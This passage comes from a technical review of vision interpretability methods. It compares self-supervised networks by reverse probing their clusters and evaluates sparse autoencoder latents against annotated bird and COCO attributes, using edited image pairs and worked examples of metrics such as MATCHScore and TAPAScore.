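| Supervised | – | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| DINO | 78.2% | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.7% | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| Supervised | – | 94.4 | 93.1 |

Reverse probing and linear probing agree fairly well across all the ResNet-50 networks, but they rank the best ones differently. Of the seven self-supervised networks listed, DINO and SwAV tie for the highest linear accuracy but have the lowest NMI. MoCo-v3 and OBoW have the highest NMI.

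The highest and lowest scores differ by less than 3 points of NMI. Repeating the clustering changed most scores by only about 0.1 points, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone retrained the same kind of network, which could matter more for the ranking. The gap between MoCo-v3's NMI and AMI implies that random predictions would have an NMI of about 20, so the useful range of the scale starts there rather than at 0.

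DINO's low position applies only to the ResNet-50 version. DINO's vision transformer scored higher than MoCo-v3's, though it had also trained for longer (800 passes through the images instead of 300). Lowe and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared clusters directly with the labels of 26 datasets. DINO was the weakest self-supervised method with a ResNet-50 and the best with a vision transformer. They suggest that a transformer trained with DINO can focus on the main subject of a photograph, while a ResNet-50 has to process the whole picture.

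Longer training had different effects on the two measures:

| Network | Passes through the images | Linear-probe accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 400 → 800 | 74.3% → 75.2% | 70.9 → 69.4 |
| SwAV | 200 → 800 | 73.9% → 75.3% | 69.2 → 68.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | 200 → 800 | 67.7% → 71.1% | 64.8 → 69.0 |

NMI can fall without the clusters becoming less meaningful. The network may have started to group images by something that people could name but that none of the 2,343 labels describes.

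### What the extra labels explain

To find out which concepts mattered, Laina and colleagues first trained probes on the ImageNet labels alone. They then added one kind of concept at a time. The last five columns show the change in NMI:

| Network | ImageNet labels only | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
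| MoCo-v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.3 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +0.0 | −0.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.3 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For most of these networks, scenes and materials add nearly as much as objects. The clusters therefore reflect the setting of a photograph as well as its main subject, even though ImageNet's creators collected pictures of particular objects. Textures matter for MoCo-v1, the oldest and weakest network, but hardly matter for the others.

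Extra labels can't reduce the true mutual information, because a probe could always ignore them. The negative numbers must therefore be estimation errors, for example from probes that overfitted the training images. The largest is almost half a point below zero, so MoCo-v3's gains of 0.2 and 0.3 for materials and scenes are too small to mean much.

Laina and colleagues' conclusion that MoCo-v3 shares very little information with concepts beyond the ImageNet categories seems too strong. With all the labels together, MoCo-v3's NMI is 71.5, which is 3.8 points higher than with the ImageNet labels alone. The changes from adding each other kind of label separately add up to only 1.3 points. Some of MoCo-v3's clusters may depend on combinations of different kinds of concept, such as an object in a particular setting, which the separate tests would miss.

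The best-known example of what the extra labels explain comes from MoCo-v2. Two of its clusters consist of images labeled "French horn" in ImageNet, so the probe can't distinguish them using that label alone. It can when the object labels are added, mainly because of "person" and related labels such as "human hand". One cluster shows people playing the instrument, and the other shows the instrument without a player. A benchmark with one label per image would treat this split of a single category as an error.

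One such pair barely changes the overall score. Suppose the two clusters are equally large, and a person appears in 90% of the images in one and 10% in the other. For these images, the label "person" reduces the uncertainty about the cluster from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. But only about one in a thousand ImageNet images shows a French horn, so the total mutual information rises by about 0.0005 bits. A gain of 2 or 3 points of NMI therefore requires many clusters that differ in this way.

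Laina and colleagues found similar pairs for other kinds of concept:

| Added labels | What distinguishes the two clusters |
|---|---|
| Scenes | Flying birds and perched birds; the inside and outside of a building |
| Materials | Images with and without hands, which the expert labels "skin" |
| Textures | Cut fruit and whole fruit; peacocks with open and closed plumage |

They picked these pairs because the added labels reduced the probe's confusion the most, so the pairs are among the clearest cases. The split may also have a cause other than the labels. Pictures of a French horn with a player may differ from the rest in background, lighting and how much of the frame the instrument fills, and any of these could have separated the clusters.

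### Places and ObjectNet

The team also tested whether the ranking would hold for other photographs. They repeated the clustering on Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs, and trained new probes, using the dataset's scene labels instead of the ImageNet labels.

| Network | NMI, 500 clusters | NMI, 1,000 clusters | AMI, 500 clusters | AMI, 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 50.9 |
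| SwAV | 57.3 | 58.0 | 54.7 | 50.4 |
| SeLa-v2 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 49.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 51.8 | 47.3 |

The order is roughly the same as on ImageNet, except that SwAV matches or beats SeLa-v2. But the test doesn't include DINO, MoCo-v3 or OBoW, so it can't show whether their ranks would stay the same.

The team reused the clusters and probes from ImageNet, without training anything new, on ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of object photographs. They measured how often a probe could predict an ObjectNet image's cluster from the experts' labels. Many ObjectNet objects have no ImageNet category, so the team used probes trained without the ImageNet labels.

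| Network | Correct clusters, ImageNet | Correct clusters, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| SeLa-v2 | 47.6% | 20.6% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 47.2% | 19.7% |
| OBoW | 46.9% | 12.2% |
| SwAV | 45.7% | 17.7% |
| MoCHi (contrastive) | 41.0% | 12.6% |
| MoCo-v2 | 40.3% | 12.7% |

Accuracy fell by more than half for every network, and OBoW dropped from third place to last. Laina and colleagues attribute the fall to the difference between the two sets of photographs. That difference could affect the experts as well as the networks under study, and the test can't separate the two effects. For example, if an expert fails to detect a chair because it is upside down, the probe gets the wrong labels even if the network's cluster is sensible.

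### Does the result depend on the clustering?

Networks that sort images into clusters during training may have an advantage in a test based on clusters. SeLa-v2, for example, has a higher NMI than DINO although its linear accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Laina and colleagues reply that these networks use different clustering algorithms from the one in the test, and that SeLa-v2 and DeepCluster-v2 trained with 3,000 clusters instead of 1,000. They also point out that the two highest-ranked networks, MoCo-v3 and OBoW, learned in other ways.

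OBoW is a doubtful example, because elsewhere they include it among the methods with a clustering mechanism. MoCo-v3 is a better one. SwAV's low score also counts against a simple bias toward clustering methods, since SwAV clusters during training. Some clustering methods may still have an advantage of a point or two, which would be enough to change the order of the leading networks.

The choice of algorithm can matter this much. SCAN starts from a MoCo network and learns its own way of assigning images to clusters. Its NMI was 69.0 with K-means clusters and 73.8 with its own. This 4.8-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst ResNet-50 networks in the earlier selection. SeLa-v1 scored lower with its own clusters (62.0) than with K-means (64.7), probably because it forces its clusters to be about the same size.

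Lowe and colleagues used six clustering procedures, and the AMI scores from any two had a correlation of at least 0.93 across networks and datasets. The correlations are high partly because some datasets are much harder than others for every procedure, but the general differences between kinds of network were also similar across procedures.

Laina and colleagues repeated the test with 500 to 3,000 clusters. From 1,000 clusters upwards, the ranking stayed mostly the same, with MoCo-v3, OBoW and DeepCluster-v2 in the lead. However, BYOL caught up with the leaders as the number of clusters grew, while PCL-v2, which combines clustering with contrastive training, fell behind. The scores still can't be compared between different numbers of clusters. On Places-365, for example, doubling the number barely changed DeepCluster-v2's NMI but lowered its AMI by nearly 5 points.

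### ImageNet labels among the inputs

The supervised vision transformer's NMI of 94.4 is far above every self-supervised score, but the test suits it unusually well. It learned to predict ImageNet's labels, those labels are among the probe's inputs, and the clusters come from the same images it trained on. There are also 1,000 clusters and 1,000 categories, so each category can have its own cluster.

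NMI measures how well the labels explain the clusters, and a high value doesn't mean that the representation encodes many concepts. In complete class collapse, a network maps each category to a single point. If K-means found all these points, the ImageNet label would determine the cluster and the NMI would be 100, even though the network had discarded everything else in the pictures. A network that also separated collies on beaches from collies indoors could easily score lower.

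Without the ImageNet labels, the experts' labels still explain much of the clustering. For OBoW, the NMI was 64.7 with ImageNet labels alone, 64.8 with the experts' labels alone and 71.5 with both. The six self-supervised networks in the ObjectNet comparison also keep nearly the same order on ImageNet when the probe has only the experts' labels, so their ranking doesn't rely on the ImageNet labels. But the comparison doesn't include a supervised network, and the experts' labels partly replace the missing ImageNet labels, since a linear classifier could predict an image's ImageNet category from them alone 46.8% of the time.

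Better evidence about the supervised lead comes from Lowe and colleagues, who didn't use ImageNet labels on datasets with other categories. They took the difference in AMI between self-supervised and supervised networks and averaged it within groups of datasets. These figures leave out MAE, a self-supervised network that did badly at grouping whole images without further training:

| Images | Self-supervised minus supervised |
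|---|---|
| Similar to ImageNet, with similar categories | −9.8 points |
| ImageNet categories in altered images or artworks | −7.5 points |
| Similar to ImageNet, with new categories | −10.7 points |
| Very different from ImageNet, such as textures or tumour tissue | +4.1 points |

The supervised networks also lead on new categories, which suggests that the labels among the inputs don't explain all of their advantage in reverse probing. Their clusters seem to match human categories better for photographs like those in ImageNet, but the self-supervised networks do better on very different images.

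It also depends on which labels one compares the clusters with. Lowe and colleagues clustered ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other artworks with labels for both the object and the art form. The AMI for each kind of label was:

| Network | Object | Art form | Object and art form together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 34 | 19 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 18 | 24 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 38 | 19 | 32 |
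| Vision transformer, DINO | 33 | 23 | 30 |
| Vision transformer, DINO with further training on ImageNet labels | 43 | 18 | 35 |

The DINO ResNet-50 looks about half as good as the supervised one when judged by objects alone, but it is better when judged by art form. The last column uses both labels at once, so it is closest to what reverse probing measures. The supervised networks still lead in that column, but the gap for the vision transformers shrinks from 5 points to 2. Training DINO further on ImageNet's labels made its clusters match objects better and art forms worse.

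### Clusters in newer networks

More recent studies have applied parts of this approach to newer networks, but without predicting clusters from a full label vector. The closest, *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), examines V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video network. Liu replaced each representation with one of eight symbols, according to which of eight learned points was nearest, much as K-means does. The symbols had 0.036 to 0.117 bits of mutual information with the clip's action category.

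Liu gives this as 1.2–3.9% of the 3 bits that eight symbols can hold. But each test compared two categories, and telling two equally common categories apart takes only 1 bit, so the symbols carried about 4–12% of the information they could have carried about the category. That is still low, and Liu takes this to mean that different actions share most of their representation and differ only by degree. But a video network could also distinguish the actions well, and eight symbols could be too coarse to preserve the differences.

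*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses K-means on transformer representations as one of several ways to find concepts, with 1,000 clusters for individual patches and 50 for whole images. It matches each annotated concept to the single cluster with the best F1. This works poorly for a concept spread over several clusters. Each of the four clusters of coloured shapes has a single colour, but the best match for "red" has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A reverse probe would score nearly the full 2 bits on the same clusters.

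*Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does without a fixed set of labels. It clusters 24,000 representations from GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots from images and written commands. For each cluster, a language model that accepts images describes what the examples nearest the centre have in common, then condenses its descriptions into one name. CLIP then scores how well the name matches the video frames in the cluster. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to annotate, but a name such as "robot arm" could fit every cluster equally well. A label that applies to every image would not improve a reverse probe's score, because it can't help to predict the cluster.

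## Matching sparse autoencoder latents to annotated attributes

Clustering puts each image in one group, but a photograph of a collie with a ball on a beach contains several things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a representation as a sum of several latents, ideally one for the dog, one for the sand and one for the ball. It learns these latents without labels, so they may not correspond to anything people would name. Researchers can test this by comparing the latents with annotations, much as Network Dissection does for units.

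### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single unit in a classic vision network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has units because each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly.

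Suppose a representation has two units but encodes three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. A latent's activation is the dot product of the representation and the latent's direction, with negative values set to zero.

| Image contains | Two units | Sand latent | Ball latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
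| Sand and ball | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit is −0.5 for both a ball and a dog, so its value doesn't distinguish them, but the three latents do. This works only if few concepts are present at once. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the latents can't detect any of them. Real representations have hundreds of units, so they can hold many more directions with little overlap.

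### How an SAE rewrites a representation

An SAE has to find such directions by itself. Its encoder turns a representation r of D numbers into L latent activations z, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation r̂:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(r − b))

r̂ = W_decᵀz + b

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b is a constant vector, and σ is a function that sets many activations to zero. Each latent has its own direction in W_dec, and r̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the activations. In the simplest version, σ only removes negative values, and training minimises

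‖r − r̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

As in the earlier formula, the second term is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most activations at zero. Other versions limit activity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations for each image, while BatchTopK keeps K per image on average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of latents, and each smaller set must also reconstruct the representation by itself.

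An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

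### Splitting and absorption

One common problem is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE may have several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an early study of SAEs on a small language model, described this problem. The golden retriever latent that split into fur, tails and muzzles is an example from images.

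In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a problem they call feature absorption. A latent seems to detect a general concept but is inactive on some examples of it because a more specific latent activates instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to leave its dog latent inactive on border collies. Suppose "dog" and "border collie" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the representation of a border collie is their sum. With one latent for each direction, both have an activation of 1, and the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activations, is 2λ. If the collie latent instead points along the sum of the directions, it can reconstruct the representation by itself with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the total loss is lower when only the collie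 latent is active.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. One latent detected words starting with S (F1 of 0.81) but was inactive on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent was a fifth as well aligned with the direction for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, it no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the word's first letter.

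Both problems make it misleading to match each concept with a single latent. If four latents each detect a different quarter of the sand images without error, the best one has a recall of only 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. If 300 of 500 dog images show breeds whose latents have absorbed "dog", the general dog latent is active only on the other 200, and its F1 is 0.57. In both cases, the SAE's latents together identify the concept perfectly. A measure of absorption alone doesn't give an overall score either, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) left such measures out of its audit of general quality metrics because they diagnose one specific failure.

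### Matching several latents to one attribute

Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a small group of latents, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It treats a latent as active on an image if its activation is above zero, and compares the images on which the latent is active with the images annotated with the attribute.

Suppose an attribute is true of images 1 to 6 and there are three latents:

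| Latent | Active on images | F1 with the attribute | F1 with images 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| C | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

1. FBMP picks A, which has the highest F1.
2. It sets aside the images that A covers, leaving 4, 5 and 6.
3. It picks B, the best match for the remaining images.
4. It joins the two latents with a logical OR, so the group is active on images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Five of these six images have the attribute, and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.83.
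5. It continues until the next latent would not improve F1 or the group reaches a size limit, usually three.

Taking the two latents with the highest F1 would give A and C, but C adds no new images, so F1 would stay at 0.67. In the experiments, adding latents by their individual scores made matches steadily worse as groups grew, while FBMP's matches improved or stayed about the same.

An OR can add images but never remove them, so a latent that is active on too many images can't be corrected later. Suppose a fourth latent is active on images 1 to 10. Its F1 is 0.75, so FBMP would pick it first and then stop, because no images with the attribute remain. Klotz and colleagues avoid this by choosing latents with a score that can favour precision:

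F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 0.5, latent A scores 0.83 and the broad latent 0.65. FBMP then picks A and B as before and reaches the better final F1. This setting generally gave the best matches, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as the default.

MATCHScore is the final F1 averaged over all attributes. The printed formula joins the latents with AND, which would give A and B a score of 0 because no image activates both. The AND is probably a misprint, since the algorithm and the later test with edited images both use OR.

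Because FBMP joins latents with OR, it can recover a concept split into kinds, such as striped sparrows and striped wrens, but not one split into components. Klotz and colleagues' motivating example is a "striped belly" that has one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Recognising a striped belly would require joining these with AND, because OR covers every bird that has stripes anywhere or a visible belly, which makes the match worse.

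### Correcting for dictionary size

An SAE with more latents, or a larger dictionary, gives FBMP more candidates, and some will match an attribute by luck. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs, with random weights, had higher scores at larger sizes. They therefore report

ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore − score of an untrained SAE

Subtracting the untrained SAE's score removes the advantage of size but can overcorrect. If untrained SAEs score 0.20 at a small size and 0.30 at a large one, trained SAEs with perfect matches at both sizes get corrected scores of 0.80 and 0.70, although the larger one is no worse. Dividing each corrected score by the largest possible improvement, as adjusted mutual information does, would give 1 in both cases. A small fall in ΔMATCHScore at large sizes may therefore come from the correction.

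### Birds, attributes and edited photographs

The attributes come from two datasets, CUB and COCO. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and each photograph has 312 yes-or-no labels in 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern. The attributes from COCO are its 80 object categories.

Klotz and colleagues used Flux2, an image-editing model, to make the edited pairs that test whether latents respond to the attribute itself. For synCUB, they gave the model a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph with the desired attribute, and instructed it to change only that attribute. For synCOCO, they used it to remove all instances of one kind of object, such as an umbrella. They didn't add objects because many additions would look unrealistic.

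| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Attributes or objects changed | 43 | 80 |
| Share flagged by a classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects left | 43 | 79 |

The classifier flagged a pair if it misclassified the changed attribute in either image. It was not very reliable, with an F1 of 0.58 on original CUB photographs and 0.42 on synthetic ones, so four of the researchers reviewed flagged pairs by eye. For synCOCO, they also reviewed every unflagged pair, so all pairs in the final set have passed a human check. They rejected 36% of the unflagged pairs, mostly because part of the object remained.

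The synCUB check was weaker because pairs that the classifier passed entered the dataset without further review. When the researchers later reviewed samples without knowing which pairs had been flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged synCUB pairs and 20.7% of the flagged ones. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs. At least a tenth of synCUB is therefore probably faulty.

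### Do the matched latents switch?

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the latents matched to an attribute respond when that attribute changes. FBMP first matches latents to attributes on the original photographs. A group of matched latents counts as on (1) if any of them is active and off (0) if none is. For each edited pair, the change is

δ = state after the edit − state before the edit

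so δ is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging δ over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits add and Δ_rem for those they remove. Then

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose 100 edits change a plain breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The "plain" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.55.

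The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, because synCOCO has no additions, so scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly. The score also doesn't measure partial changes. If removing an umbrella lowers the umbrella latent's activation from 5 to 0.1, the latent still counts as on.

Latents matched to an edited attribute could score well by changing in the right direction even if many other latents changed too. Klotz and colleagues therefore also measured how often the groups of latents matched to unedited attributes switched. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they describe as low. But the synCUB figure means that editing one attribute of a bird switches the groups for about a fifth of the others. Some of this is inevitable because attributes can share latents. For example, "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may both be matched to a latent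 for yellow.

### Which metrics recognise a trained SAE

Klotz and colleagues trained the four kinds of SAE described earlier on representations of whole images from CLIP and DINOv2. The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 latents, and most of the SAEs allowed 32 active latents per image. The team then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using CLIP representations:

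| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Match with annotations | Clearly lower without training |
| TAPAScore | Response to edits | Near zero without training |
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little difference |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | How well a predictor can relate latents to attributes | Little difference on CUB, lower without training on COCO |
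| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

Random weighted sums roughly preserve the distances between representations, which helps explain the last result. An untrained SAE can keep similar images together without having any latents that people could name. CKNNA correctly measures how well similar images stay together, but it doesn't measure interpretability.

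An entirely untrained SAE is also an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov and colleagues used a harder one for language models, in which they kept part of the SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72). Klotz and colleagues didn't test partly random SAEs, so it's unclear whether MATCHScore and TAPAScore would distinguish them from fully trained ones.

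### Larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

The effect of dictionary size depended on the kind of SAE. With CLIP representations, the results were:

| SAE | Size with the best match, CUB | Response to edits, synCUB | Response to edits, synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Similar pattern to the match | Falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Similar pattern to the match | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
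| TopK | 2,048 | Best at small sizes, then falls sharply | Falls at large sizes |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK result may be due to large dictionaries having many narrow latents. With 32 active latents per image, the average latent is active on 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 but on only 0.8% in one of 4,096. The larger dictionary might have separate latents for several species with spotted breasts. Combining these with OR would match "spotted" well in ordinary photographs, but the latents could stay inactive when an edit adds spots to a different species.

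Across all the SAEs, a better match with the annotations correlated with a better response to edits on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for FBMP and negative for single latents. A good match is therefore not enough to predict how latents respond to edits.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to other networks. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the synCUB edits at the largest sizes. Some of the best dictionaries also had only 256 or 512 latents, fewer than the 768 or more units that CLIP's large vision transformer uses to represent an image. This is unusual because SAEs are generally meant to find more concepts than there are units.

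The SAEs fell well short of linear probes on the same representations. Chanin and colleagues found the same for first letters in language models. Part of the gap is expected, because a probe can learn from the labels how to weight every unit, while FBMP can only choose up to three existing latents and join them with OR. The gap therefore doesn't show that the SAEs have lost the information.

### What the labels and on-off activations hide

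A low match can also come from the annotations. FBMP matched latents to "orange upperparts", but three of their four top-activating images lacked that label. The birds in these images had orange undersides, so the latents seemed to detect orange regardless of its position. For "striped breast", a bird with visible stripes was mislabeled. "Purple underparts" also matched poorly, probably because very few birds in the collection have them, which left the SAE too few examples to learn from.

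CUB's labels are often inconsistent. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 attributes in species where most photographs have the attribute, and found that only 57.5% of the individual photographs had the matching label. Some of the differences must be genuine, because birds of one species vary and a photograph may not show the belly, but many are likely to be mistakes. As with the missing sand labels, such mistakes can lower the F1 of a good latent. They can also lead FBMP to choose the wrong latents, which makes the TAPAScore unreliable.

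Treating latents as on or off discards how active they are. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately because they consider a latent poorly separated if it represents different things when weakly and strongly active. They also tried a matching method that uses the full activations. It was competitive with FBMP on COCO at small and moderate sizes, but its corrected scores on CUB were close to zero. FBMP's latents also responded better to the edits. However, TAPAScore treats latents as on or off too, so it may favour FBMP, which selects them on the same basis.

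### Scoring latents without labels

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed a score for individual latents that needs no annotations. If a latent detects only one thing, the images that activate it should look alike. The monosemanticity score compares every pair of images with a separate network, usually DINOv2, and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the latent strongly:

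score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and the sums cover all pairs of different images. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, although the text describes a weighted average. For example, if a latent is fully active on 10 of 1,000 images and inactive on the rest, and any two of the 10 have a similarity of 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9, but the printed formula gives 0.00008. The published scores go up to 1.00, so they must be weighted averages.

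CLIP's original units scored at most 0.01, while the best latents in SAEs with the same number of latents as units scored 0.57 to 0.86. This gap probably exaggerates how polysemantic the units are. Most units are nonzero on every image, and the rescaling turns an average value into a weight of perhaps 0.5. Nearly all pairs of images therefore count, which pulls the score towards the similarity of two random photographs. This doesn't happen with latents that are usually zero.

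Pach and colleagues' score, unlike Klotz and colleagues', is meant to help researchers find the clearest latents among thousands. People's judgements agreed with it in 79% of comparisons. Klotz and colleagues averaged Pach and colleagues' score over all latents to rate a whole SAE, but they acknowledge that it was not designed for this. The score also can't reveal absorption. A dog latent that is inactive on collies could still score highly, because every image that activates it shows a dog.

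### Collages of known objects

Another way to avoid incomplete annotations is to build images from known parts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made twelve datasets of collages for *Archetypal SAE* (2025). Each collage combines four different objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as kinds of gem. The researchers trained SAEs with as many latents as there were objects in the set and, for each object, looked for the latent and threshold that best predicted whether it was present.

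Standard SAEs had an accuracy of 80–83%, but this measure also counts correct absences, so even a latent that is never active can score high. With 20 objects, each is missing from 80% of the collages, so such a latent would be right 80% of the time. With 9 objects, it would be right 56% of the time. If the twelve datasets range evenly from 9 to 20 objects, it would average about 71%.

Fel and colleagues' own SAE reached 95–96%. Each latent's direction must be a weighted average of real representations or, in a second version, very close to one. They designed it mainly to make SAEs more consistent between training runs. On a scale where 1 means that two runs found the same directions, the second version scored 0.93 on DINOv2, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE. Consistency also matters for matching, since the latents that match "spotted breast" in one run may have no equivalent in the next.

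The collages are good for comparing methods because the correct answer is known. But they contain few kinds of object and no natural scenes, so they can't show how an SAE with thousands of latents would handle ordinary photographs.

### Birds with unfamiliar attributes

The 33 species and 45 candidate attributes for synCUB came from SUB, a dataset by Bader and colleagues. Bader and colleagues kept 32 of the attributes after checks by a model and by people, and generated 38,400 images of birds with one unusual attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, to test concept bottleneck models. These models predict a list of attributes and then use only this list to name the species. If such a model predicts a blue crown for the altered jay, it is probably inferring the attribute from the species.

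| | Attributes in CUB photographs | New attribute in SUB | Absence of the usual attribute in SUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Model with the best score on new attributes | 77.9% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 79.4% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The standard model did very well on ordinary photographs, partly because the test used one fixed list of attributes for each species. On the altered birds, it detected fewer than half of the new attributes, while people detected nearly all of them. Some models were right about absent attributes over 90% of the time but detected hardly any new ones, which suggests they answered "no" to most questions.

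SUB contains pictures of different birds, not the same bird before and after a change. It can therefore test whether a model recognises a yellow crown on an unfamiliar species, but not whether the crown alone caused a latent to activate. Klotz and colleagues made synCUB to test the latter.

### Using latents to describe what class labels omit

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use latents to describe a dataset instead of a network. They trained an SAE on CLIP's representations of image patches and had GPT-4o name each latent from the images that activate it most. For each class, they then sorted the latents into three types:

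- Target concepts, such as a turtle's shell, are needed to recognise the class.
- Context concepts, such as water, appear with the class but are not needed to recognise it.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class.

The method separates targets from context by hiding parts of each image. For each latent, it measures how much CLIP's match with the class name falls when the region where the latent is active is hidden, and how much of the match remains when everything else is hidden. Latents with a high average on these two measures are targets. A context latent counts as a bias if its average activation on the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other context latents.

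Matching latents to attributes can recover much of what a single label leaves out. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle images show a beach and only 15% are underwater, but all have the same label. Matching also revealed that "mannequin" images often include necklaces, and that many "ice skating rink" images in SUN397, a collection of scenes, were taken in New York City.

To check that latents reliably detect annotated attributes, *ConceptScope* chose the best single latent and threshold for each attribute in six datasets. It compared the latent's F1 with that of a method in which LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal model, describes each image and a language model decides whether the description implies the attribute. *Beyond SAEs* later based its sparse probing test on this evaluation.

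| Kind of attribute | Best single latent | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The latents did better than the descriptions on everything except actions. They had some advantage because the researchers used labelled training images to choose the latents and their thresholds, while a description may leave out an attribute simply because nobody asked about it.

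Absorption could also distort these dataset descriptions. If an SAE's latent for turtles on sand has absorbed "sand", the general sand latent will be inactive on those images, and the method will underestimate how many of them show a beach.

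## Free-text descriptions and tests with people

ImageNet has no class for babies, but when the self-supervised network SeLa clustered ImageNet's photographs, one cluster consisted of pictures of babies. Its most common label was "bassinet". *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* gives this as an example of a concept that ImageNet's labels miss. Like the units whose concepts were missing from Broden, such a cluster can score badly even if anyone could see what its images have in common.

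A longer list helps but still leaves something out. Some researchers therefore describe each unit or latent in free text. Others show people the images that activate it and test whether those people understand what it responds to.

### From captions to multimodal models

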